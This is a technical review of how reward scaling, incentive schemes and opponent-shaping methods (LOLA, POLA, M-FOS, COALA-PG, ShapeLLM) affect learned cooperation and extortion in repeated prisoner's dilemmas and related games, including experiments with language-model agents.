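Changing the ratios between the gaps between payoffs produces a different game. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) separates this kind of change from changes in size and offset by subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by T − P. Defecting on a cooperator (T) then always has a payoff of 1, and mutual defection (P) always has a payoff of 0. The two remaining numbers are the reward for mutual cooperation, r = (R − P)/(T − P), and the loss from being exploited, s = (P − S)/(T − P).

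| T, R, P, S | How it relates to the standard payoffs | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | Standard payoffs | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 15, 9, 3, 0 | Multiplied by 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2, 0, −2, −3 | Lowered by 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | Negative payoffs, a different game | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | Only T lowered, a different game | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first three rows are the same game in different units. No choice of c and b turns the standard payoffs into the negative payoffs. So if two experiments with different payoffs give different results, the first thing to check is whether r and s differ, because if they do, the agents were playing different games.

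### Where a learner has units

Tripling the payoffs triples the gradient of a naive policy-gradient learner's return, so each update is three times as large, as if the researcher had tripled the step size. The learner may learn faster, or it may overshoot.

Adding a large constant to every payoff makes estimates of the slope noisier, although it doesn't change the true slope or the average estimate. The simplest estimator makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Under the standard payoffs, no return is negative, so every action an agent tries becomes more likely, and the better ones gain more. Under the negative payoffs, no return is positive, so every action it tries becomes less likely. Most implementations reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, such as an estimate of the average return.

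The size of the payoffs can also affect how much a learner explores. An ε-greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimate except on a small share of moves, ε, when it picks another. The gap between the estimates doesn't change that share. A softmax learner picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimate and τ is a fixed temperature. With two actions whose estimates differ by 1 and τ = 1, it picks the better one 73% of the time. If the payoffs and estimates triple, that rises to 95%, so it explores much less.

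Policy-gradient learners can avoid most of this by normalising returns, which means subtracting the mean of a batch and dividing by its standard deviation. A return of 9 in a batch with mean 6 and standard deviation 3 becomes 1. If the rewards are tripled, the numbers become 27, 18 and 9, and the normalised return is still 1. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that a plain policy-gradient learner with normalised returns makes the same updates when rewards are scaled or shifted. This is exact for scaling. For shifting, the proof assumes that the constant adds the same amount to the return at every step, but in an episode with a fixed end, it is added fewer times to the returns of later steps. Normalising makes the results of naive learners independent of the units, but it doesn't make the learners cooperate.

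### Incentives of a fixed size

Normalising also doesn't help if a scheme has already added a fixed payment to the reward. In MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), which Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, agents acknowledge one another with tokens worth a fixed amount x. In a prisoner's dilemma, as Altmann and colleagues work out, two cooperators gain 2x each, a lone cooperator gains x, and the defector who exploits it loses x. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting against a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and against a defector if S + x ≥ P. Both conditions hold when

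x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

For the negative payoffs, P − S is 1 and (T − R)/3 is 1/3, so the token must be worth at least 1. MATE's designers used this value, and Altmann and colleagues note that other incentive schemes use it without further analysis. If the payoffs triple, the token must be worth at least 3.

| Outcome for the player | Negative payoffs, token 1 | Tripled payoffs, token 1 | Tripled payoffs, token 3 |
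|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Defects on a cooperator | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Both defect | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| Is exploited | −2 | −8 | −6 |

In the middle column, a player facing a cooperator gets −1 whether it cooperates or defects, and a player facing a defector gets 2 less by cooperating than by defecting. Defecting is therefore never worse, although the underlying game has the same equilibria as before. Adding a constant to every payoff would not cause this problem, because both terms in the condition are differences between payoffs, so the constant cancels out.

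### Exchanging differences instead of tokens

Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), replaces the token with a difference between rewards. Each step of the game is followed by an exchange:

1. An agent that did at least as well as its own value estimate predicted sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
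3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it received to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

Suppose one player keeps defecting on a partner who keeps cooperating, under the standard payoffs. The defector reports 5. The partner has averaged 0, so it replies with −5. The defector then gets 5 − 5 = 0 and the partner gets 0 + 5 = 5, so T and S are swapped. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is now dominant, so the learners no longer face a dilemma, as with other redesigned rewards that have this effect. When the payoffs triple, the reply triples too.

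The exact swap requires the partner's average to have fallen to S. In general, the defector receives the partner's average. After a long spell of mutual cooperation, that average is still close to 3, so a single defection brings the defector about 3, the same as cooperating would have. In that case, DRIVE removes the gain from defecting but barely punishes it, because Altmann and colleagues chose to use the average so that one unlucky step would not trigger a large transfer.

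The researchers tested DRIVE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, in the Coin Game with two and with four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. In the Coin Game, an agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. They trained each method 20 times, for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes each. Because the rewards themselves would change, they measured behaviour: the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, the own-coin rate, and how late in the episode agents still found apples.

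With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE had the highest own-coin rates in the two-agent Coin Game. DRIVE was slightly ahead with four agents, and MATE was slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then multiplied the rewards by a factor that changed during training, in four ways:

- **Linear increase:** the factor rises from 1 to 5.
- **Exponential decay:** it falls from 1 to about 0.02.
- **Steps:** it starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs.
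- **Damped cosine:** it swings between zero and a shrinking maximum, with a small constant added to the reward.

DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under the first three. Under the fourth, its cooperation fell when the factor came close to zero, where all payoffs are nearly equal and there is no dilemma, and then recovered. MATE, with its token fixed at 1, lost cooperation in every case except Harvest with the linear increase, and sometimes ended up less cooperative than naive learners. LIO, in which agents learn what rewards to give one another, maintained cooperation in the four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated elsewhere. These rewards had a fixed maximum, such as 3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

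The token condition explains only part of MATE's failure. Under exponential decay, the required token in the prisoner's dilemma shrinks from 1 to about 0.02, so a token of 1 is more than enough, but MATE failed there too. Perhaps tokens much larger than the environment's rewards keep agents from learning what they need to from those rewards, but the experiment doesn't test this. Inequity aversion never beat naive learning in either Coin Game. The scale of the payoffs is unlikely to be the reason, because the method's two coefficients multiply differences between rewards, so its penalties grow with the payoffs.

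The comparison with opponent shaping is weaker than it looks because Altmann and colleagues didn't train LOLA or its later variant, POLA, under the four schedules. They took the results for both methods from earlier papers and assumed that changing the rewards wouldn't affect those results.

DRIVE also relies on agents to report truthfully. In a two-player game, a defector that never sends its reward receives no reply and no penalty, so it keeps T. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, but only if the defector sends its reward. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reports can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. A neighbour can also lie. Step 3 gives a neighbour more when it reports a lower average, so if the adjustments were real payments between owners, each owner would gain by understating its agent's average.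 DRIVE's solution to the problem of units is therefore safest where one designer controls all the agents.

### Q-learners that cooperate

Q-learners are the main exception to the rule that independent learners end up defecting. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which two Q-learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + b and S = −b. With b = 0.2 and 1% exploration, the outcome depended on the learning rate α (the weight of each new experience) and the discount factor γ. Cooperation was high when α was small and γ was large, and low but persistent when both were small. The agents defected at other settings.

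*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) also found that groups cooperate when α is small and γ is large. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), which adds feedback about reputation, raising α still undermined cooperation and raising γ still helped.

The agents in Ding and colleagues' experiment sustained cooperation through a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov. A Pavlov player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one of two Pavlov players defects, both defect in the next round, and then both return to cooperation. The defector gains T − R at once and loses R − P a round later, so the threat works only if

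γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In Ding and colleagues' game, the right-hand side is b, which is 0.2, so any γ above 0.2 is enough. The right-hand side is 2/2 for the standard payoffs and 1/1 for the negative payoffs. Both equal 1, so no discount factor below 1 lets Pavlov deter defection in either of the two games that researchers use most. Lowering T from 5 to 4 in the standard payoffs reduces the threshold to 1/2.

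Simulations confirm that this ratio matters. In one of the set-ups in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024), mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome at b = 0.1 and mutual defection the only one at b = 0.4. At 0.2 and 0.3 both were stable, and the outcome depended on the starting point. Adding 2 to each of the negative payoffs gives 2, 1, 0 and −1, which is the same game with b = 1. The cooperating Q-learners and the defecting policy-gradient learners of Foerster and colleagues therefore differed in payoffs as well as algorithm. The temptation relative to the gain from cooperating was five times as large for the policy-gradient learners, which makes the conflict between the two results less direct.

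Schaefer mapped the boundary between cooperation and defection more thoroughly, running 100 games of a million rounds for each of 150,000 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. Each learner had its own table of estimates and remembered the previous round. Schaefer counted a pair as cooperative only if it returned to cooperation after mutual defection and neither player was exploited more than half the time, which rules out grim trigger. Most cooperative pairs always cooperated, played Pavlov, or alternated together between cooperation and defection. The payoffs favour cooperation more when r is higher and s is lower, and they must favour it more strongly when the learners explore more.

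By that measure, the standard payoffs should suit Q-learners better than the negative ones, since r is 0.5 in both games but s is 0.25 with the standard payoffs and 0.5 with the negative ones. This extends Schaefer's result slightly, because the simulations start at r = 0.525. The self-interest level ranks the two games in the opposite order, so Q-learners can find cooperation even in a game that is hard by that standard.

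The size and offset of the payoffs both matter when researchers choose starting estimates without regard to them, as they often do. A change of units that triples both the payoffs and the starting estimates also triples every value in an ε-greedy learner's table, so the learner makes exactly the same moves.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from always defecting to Pavlov if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. For example, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, γ = 0.6 and no exploration, suppose the estimates after mutual defection start at 4 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. Defecting for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so the estimate for defecting falls towards 2.5 as the agents defect. Once it drops below 3, both try cooperating. For a while they alternate between cooperating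 and defecting, which lowers the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation. They then settle into Pavlov if the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between about 4.4 and 7.5.

Tripling the payoffs without changing the starting estimates makes permanent defection worth 7.5. The estimate for defecting then rises from 4 instead of falling, and the agents never try anything else. Adding 3 to every original payoff has the same effect, because permanent defection is then worth 10. Starting all estimates at zero, a common default, is optimistic under the negative payoffs, where permanent defection is worth −50 at γ = 0.96, and pessimistic under the standard ones, where it is worth 25.

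Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to small amounts of exploration and observed similar behaviour in deep Q-learners. But their two players share one table, so both switch to cooperation in the same round, which separate learners won't necessarily do. Schaefer used separate learners, and they also cooperated less when their estimates started at the value of mutual defection rather than mutual cooperation, though the boundary stayed in roughly the same place.

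### Losing cooperation after learning it

Larger rewards can also destroy cooperation that agents already have. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) started with cooperative agents, continued training them with every reward multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 4, and recorded how long cooperation lasted. They tested the agents on the original rewards and counted cooperation as lost after five failed tests in a row.

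The suspected cause was the value estimate. Many policy-gradient methods train one neural network to choose actions and predict returns, using the same lower layers for both. Normalising keeps the signal for choosing actions about the same size when rewards grow, but the errors in predicted returns grow with the rewards. In one update that Hao and colleagues inspected, the prediction signal in the shared layers was 12 times as strong as the action signal at the original reward scale, and 56 times as strong when rewards were four times as large.

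The experiment used three versions of the training method. In the first, errors in predicting returns could change the network's shared layers. In the second, the network still learned to predict returns, but the errors could not change those layers. The third had no value estimate. The table shows how many of 60 runs lost cooperation in MinEx, a repeated game in which two agents each specialise in one good and trade. These runs used the Adam optimiser, which adapts each parameter's step size to its recent gradients.

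| Rewards multiplied by | Errors reach shared layers | Errors blocked | No value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

Every row has the same incentives and requires the same discount factor for cooperation. A researcher who used only the first version might conclude either that cooperation in MinEx is stable or that it always collapses, depending on the units.

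In a small two-agent reconstruction of Clean Up, Hao and colleagues trained the agents with plain gradient descent, which uses the same step size for all parameters. Cooperation broke down in 11 of 20 runs with the first version at a factor of 4, and in no other condition. When they swapped the optimisers, no MinEx run lost cooperation with plain gradient descent, but every Clean Up run did with Adam, at every scale and even without a value estimate. Prediction errors in the shared layers are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation to break down.

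The Clean Up agents had learned to cooperate by imitating a scripted teacher rather than through reward, which makes the failures under Adam hard to interpret. The optimiser may have disrupted stable cooperation, or it may have let the agents learn that cleaning less brought more reward. In both environments, a single network controlled both agents, and the main comparisons started from one cooperative policy per environment. Hao and colleagues repeated the Clean Up comparison with four slightly altered copies of that policy and found the same pattern, but they did not test independently trained cooperative policies.

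### Larger penalties in a prompt

Language-model agents can respond to the size of payoffs without any training. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish and that it should minimise its penalties. These were 0 for exploiting the other player, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in total, in five languages.

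The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten factors. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the cooperation rate was when players were told they were cooperative rather than selfish.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", penalties of at most 1 | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
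| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary-sized. Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the penalties grew. Because the models changed in different directions, their combined cooperation rate varied by only 15 percentage points, less than the individual rates of three of the five models. To test whether the variation was due to chance, Han and colleagues shuffled the factors among games 2,000 times. For four of the models, no shuffle produced a range as large as the one in the real data.

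Step sizes and starting estimates can't explain these changes, since the models didn't learn between games. Only the numbers in the text were scaled. The models may treat a penalty of 0.02 as negligible next to a story about a criminal interrogation, or they may handle decimals differently from whole numbers. Most of the change occurred at factors of 1 or below, which fits either explanation. The reversed effect of "cooperative" also has several possible explanations, one being that the models took a cooperative suspect to be one who helps the interrogators.

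The comparison between languages is less reliable than the comparison between scales. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise a reward, so differences between languages could come from that wording. The wording was the same at every scale, so it can't explain changes between scales within a language. For each model, those changes were about twice as large in some languages as in others.

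## How can agents learn to cooperate when their rewards are left alone?

Opponent shaping changes the learning rule but not the environment's rewards. The shaping agent still maximises only its own return, partly by influencing what its partner learns. In a social dilemma, this can lead two selfish agents to cooperate, but it can also let one exploit the other.

### Looking one learning step ahead

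LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, is the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed after finding that naive learners defect. A naive learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the partner's current policy. A LOLA agent improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the partner has taken one more learning step. It assumes that the partner is naive, so that Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the partner's assumed step size. Because this step depends on θ₁, agent 1 can calculate how a change in its own policy would change what the partner learns next. The update becomes

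θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · Σₖ (∂V₁/∂θ₂ₖ) · ∂²V₂/(∂θ₁ ∂θ₂ₖ),

where k runs over the partner's parameters. Without the last term this is the naive update. The first factor in the last term is what agent 1 would gain if the partner's parameter k went up. The second is how far agent 1's policy affects the partner's own incentive to raise that parameter.

The worked example in the first section shows why LOLA can produce tit-for-tat. The two learners had a benefit b = 2, a cost c = 1 and a step size of 0.1. Both started at p = q = 0.5, where p and q are the chances of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after it defected. The naive gradient is −0.5 for both probabilities. LOLA's extra term adds 2η to the gradient for p and subtracts 2η from the gradient for q. Agent 1 gains when its partner cooperates, and the partner's incentive to cooperate grows with p − q, so a selfish agent has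 a reason to widen that difference.

With η = 1, the first step moves p to 0.65 and q to 0.25, and the second moves them to about 0.87 and 0.02. The difference p − q is now 0.85, and cooperating becomes worthwhile for the partner, even a naive one, at 1/2. But the result depends on η. In this example, p rises at the first step only if η is above 1/4, and at η = 0.1 both probabilities fall, as they do for naive learners.

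In the original experiment, 50 pairs of LOLA agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs at γ = 0.96. They averaged −1.06 per step, close to the −1 of steady cooperation, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues reported an 81% probability of playing tit-for-tat for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of naive pairs cooperated, since that would have raised their average to about −1.8. When LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, their probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% and their average reward to −1.17.

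A selfish learner would also prefer LOLA to naive learning in this game. Against a naive partner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and a naive learner −1.99. Against a LOLA partner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.04 and the naive learner −1.54. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent that expects its partner to use LOLA. It failed to exploit a LOLA agent, and both scored slightly lower than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

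To do all this, the agent needs to know the partner's payoffs, current parameters, learning rule and step size. If the parameters are hidden, the agent can use a model fitted to the partner's observed actions, but in the Coin Game, LOLA agents cooperated less when they used fitted models.

### The same policy in different parameters

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a less obvious weakness of LOLA. The way agents store their policies as numbers can affect which equilibrium they reach, as well as how fast they reach it, even when the policies produce the same behaviour. Suppose one agent stores a number θ, while another stores half of θ and doubles it before use. They behave identically, but with the same learning rate, a gradient step changes the second agent's behaviour four times as much.

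Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of storing a policy that remembers one round: a table with one entry per situation, a neural network, and a table whose entries were mixed by a reversible linear transformation, so it could still represent every policy. The payoffs were equivalent to the negative payoffs. The results table gives the average probability of cooperating after 20 runs, with tit-for-tat for comparison. POLA is their method, described below.

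| Method and storage | Opening round | Both cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
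| POLA, network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| POLA, mixed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

LOLA found perfect tit-for-tat with the plain table but never with the mixed one, although the game, the partner and the available policies were the same. With networks it mostly failed, but in a milder version of the dilemma, where the self-interest level is 0.8 instead of 2/3, the agents returned cooperation about 97% of the time.

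POLA, or proximal LOLA, measures the size of a step by how much the behaviour changes, not by how much the parameters change. Agent 1 looks for the new policy π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β · D(π₁, π₁′),

where D measures how different the new policy's action probabilities are from the old ones and β sets the penalty for moving far. The partner's next policy π₂′ is the solution to the same kind of problem for V₂, given π₁′. Nothing in these two problems refers to parameters. Zhao and colleagues prove that agents which behave identically before the update also behave identically after it, provided that each problem has a single best solution.

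Agents can rarely solve these problems exactly, so the practical versions take many small gradient steps towards a solution. This is why the POLA rows in the table still differ somewhat, and why each update takes a lot of computation. In a version of the game where agents remembered the whole history, every POLA update took 200 steps, each with its own simulated games. The POLA agents cooperated far more consistently than LOLA agents there, and still defected against a partner that always defected. They did about as well when they had to model the partner from its actions.

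### Assuming a naive partner

When two LOLA agents learn together, each treats the other as a naive learner, and both are wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, define what it would take to be right. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two agents' updates and α their step size. The updates are consistent if

f₁ = α · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁ and f₂ = α · ∂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂,

so that each agent responds to the step the other really takes. One could try to get there by stacking assumptions, with a second-order agent that expects a LOLA partner, a third-order agent that expects a second-order partner, and so on. That sequence doesn't always settle down. COLA instead trains two neural networks to output a pair of updates that satisfies both equations as nearly as possible.

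In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method that Willi and colleagues tried ended in mutual defection when the assumed step size was 0.03. At a step size of 1.0, COLA agents came close to the highest total payoff, with a noisy policy that only roughly resembled tit-for-tat, and the higher-order versions of LOLA diverged. These results are a poor test of consistency because COLA, which was designed to be consistent, was less consistent than plain LOLA at the smaller step size. Its updates violated the consistency equations by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.002 for LOLA's.

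Consistency also does not remove LOLA's overconfidence. Willi and colleagues show this with the Tandem game, where two players choose numbers x and y, and each player's loss is (x + y)² minus twice their own number. Naive learners settle where x + y = 1. A LOLA agent raises its number further because it expects the other to lower theirs. When both do this with a step size of 0.1, the sum settles at about 1.31, and players with equal numbers each have a loss of 0.41 instead of 0. Earlier work had attributed this to LOLA's inaccurate model of its partner, but Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can also fail to stay at the naive outcome. They conclude that opponent shaping remains "arrogant" even when the agents predict each other correctly.

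### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA agents look only a step or so ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the partner's whole course of learning as a second game, played on top of the first. One move in this larger game is a complete episode of the original one:

1. The shaping agent, called M-FOS, chooses a policy for the next episode.
2. The two agents play the episode.
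3. The partner updates its policy with its own learning rule.
4. After 100 such episodes, M-FOS adjusts how it chooses policies, so as to raise its total reward over all of them.

M-FOS learns by ordinary trial and error from the effects of its choices over the 100 episodes, so it doesn't need the partner's payoffs or learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, however, it had access to the partner's latest policy. The table gives average rewards per step with the negative payoffs.

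| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS cooperated almost perfectly with a copy of itself, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, but it exploited every other partner. Against a naive learner, it played tit-for-tat until the partner became cooperative, then switched between defecting and offering the partner just enough to keep it cooperating. The naive learner earned less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting. The pair's collective return does not show this exploitation, because it was higher for M-FOS and a naive learner (−2.65) than for two naive learners (−3.96).

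The offer in that second phase resembles extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. With the standard payoffs, an extorter might cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 7/26 after exploiting its partner, 1/2 after being exploited, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always cooperates then earns about 1.9 per round, and the extorter earns about 3.7. If the partner always defected, it would earn only 1, so an agent that learns selfishly learns to cooperate. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against a partner that always found a best response to its next policy, M-FOS came close to this strategy and averaged −0.71.

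Extortion and tit-for-tat both make cooperation the partner's best reply. They differ in how much of the gain from cooperation the partner keeps, and a shaping agent has no reason to leave the partner more than is needed to make it cooperate.

Whether M-FOS cooperates also depends on how it is trained. Lu and colleagues used two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm produced the exploitation shown in the table, but PPO produced mutual cooperation (−1.03 for M-FOS and −1.02 for LOLA). Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when the researchers trained them first against only naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Without such a schedule, two M-FOS agents are independent learners in a larger game, and the outcome depends, as usual, on where they start. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*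 (2024) likewise states that training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training M-FOS agents on each other produces reciprocity.

In Chicken, Lu and colleagues saw two LOLA agents crash, as Hutter had. With a penalty of 100 for a crash, the pair averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about 0. LOLA even outscored M-FOS, 0.87 to −0.94, because it committed to going straight after its first update. Once M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5. Khan and colleagues later reduced M-FOS to a single network, called Shaper, for use in larger worlds.

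### Why extorters end up cooperating with each other

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to offer an explanation for why an algorithm designed to exploit its partner would cooperate with a copy of itself. A learning-aware agent, as they define it, observes several episodes in a row and so can see its partner learn. They use the game's negative payoffs with 2 added to each.

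First, they trained learning-aware agents against naive learners. The agents learned extortion, even when they started out always defecting. The researchers then trained two of these extorters against each other, and both became cooperative. This is plausible given the extortion strategy above. Two players who both use it eventually fall into mutual defection and stay there, but each would earn more by giving in to the other's demands. When both learn to do so, neither can exploit the other any more, and they approach mutual cooperation.

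Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents cooperated robustly, while groups of only learning-aware agents defected. In a mixed group, naive partners give an agent an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and learning-aware partners then give it one to move from extortion to cooperation. Without naive learners, agents never observe how a partner's learning responds to their behaviour, so they get no signal that defection lowers their long-term reward.

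Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain why LOLA agents became worse at cooperating when they looked further ahead. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. Over a few steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the actual partner, which is itself a shaping agent, so both pressures are present. Over 20 steps, it drifts far from the actual partner, and only the pressure to extort remains. Two agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned little, but they had learned to extort rather than to defect unconditionally. When the researchers froze one and trained a new naive learner against it, the frozen agent extorted the newcomer.

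These experiments used exact returns. For larger problems, the paper introduces a learning rule called COALA-PG, which corrects how shaping agents assign credit to their actions. Naive learners usually update from a batch of many games played in parallel, so a single action has only a small effect on what they learn, but that effect spreads to every game in the next batch. Suppose an agent defects once in a batch of 100 games and gains 2. If this makes its partner slightly less cooperative and lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 in each of the next 100 games, the total loss is 5, so defecting was a mistake. A rule that compares the full gain of 2 with the average loss of 0.05 would wrongly favor defecting. COALA-PG divides the current game's reward by the size of the batch, so it compares 0.02 with 0.05. According to Meulemans and colleagues, M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode.

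The correction determined whether agents learned to cooperate. In mixed groups with recurrent networks, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, while the same networks trained with M-FOS's rule ended in defection. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they faced and had to infer it from the partner's play. Over five runs in a two-player version of Clean Up, pairs of COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more fairly, used the beam less and earned more than agents trained with the earlier rules. Naive learners did much more of the cleaning than their COALA-PG partners. They still earned more than naive learners paired with agents trained with the other rules, so being shaped doesn't have to leave the partner worse off.

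### Learning who the partner is during play

The mixed groups need two kinds of learner, one that updates quickly and one that observes those updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single kind of agent can play both roles. Through in-context learning, a network can use the history of an episode to adapt to its partner within that episode, while its weights stay fixed. Its partner therefore faces a fast learner that is open to extortion, even though the agent's weights change only slowly.

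To encourage this ability, the researchers had each agent play half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating. Episodes lasted 100 rounds, and agents didn't know whom they were playing. The experiment used two training methods. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method with a value estimate. Predictive policy improvement trains a network to predict the course of the game, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that turn out well. Over ten runs, agents trained with either method came to cooperate with other learning agents.

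Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Agents defected when they played only other learning agents. They also defected when they still met the fixed strategies but were told at the start of each episode whom they were facing, presumably because they no longer had to work it out and adapt during play. The second result shows that varied partners alone aren't enough to produce cooperation.

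They also tested the proposed chain of causes one link at a time. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise them and respond well within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. When they trained two extorters against each other, both moved towards cooperation. With A2C, however, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

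The episodes have a fixed length, and a known last round should in principle undo cooperation. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable learner might learn to exploit the ending, so the result may not carry over to larger models as directly as the paper suggests.

### Shaping between language models

Language-model agents can also shape one another through further training. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted M-FOS and Shaper into a method for these agents called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. Each move was a single token, and an episode lasted 20 rounds. The naive player saw the previous round and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each combination of moves had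 occurred, and it updated only after five episodes, so its training signal included the effects of its partner's learning.

The study covered four repeated games, plus a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a different reward for the shaper. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive players, each | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
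| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's reward changed | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The first four rows use the same method, but whether the partner benefited depended on the game. In Stag Hunt, the shaper does best when both players hunt the stag, so it led its partner to do so, whereas 90% of naive pairs ended up hunting hares. In Matching Pennies, one player wins what the other loses, so the shaper could gain only at its partner's expense. In Chicken, the total reward stayed at about 4, and the shaper only got the other player to be the one who swerved.

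In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper kept its partner cooperating while defecting almost all the time itself. The collective return doubled, from 2 to about 4, but the partner's share was close to nothing. Oddly, the partner didn't learn to defect, though it would have earned more by doing so. Perhaps a model that almost always cooperates samples defection too rarely to learn that it earns more reward. If so, the result partly reflects a weakness in how the naive partner explores, and a learner that kept trying other moves might be harder to exploit.

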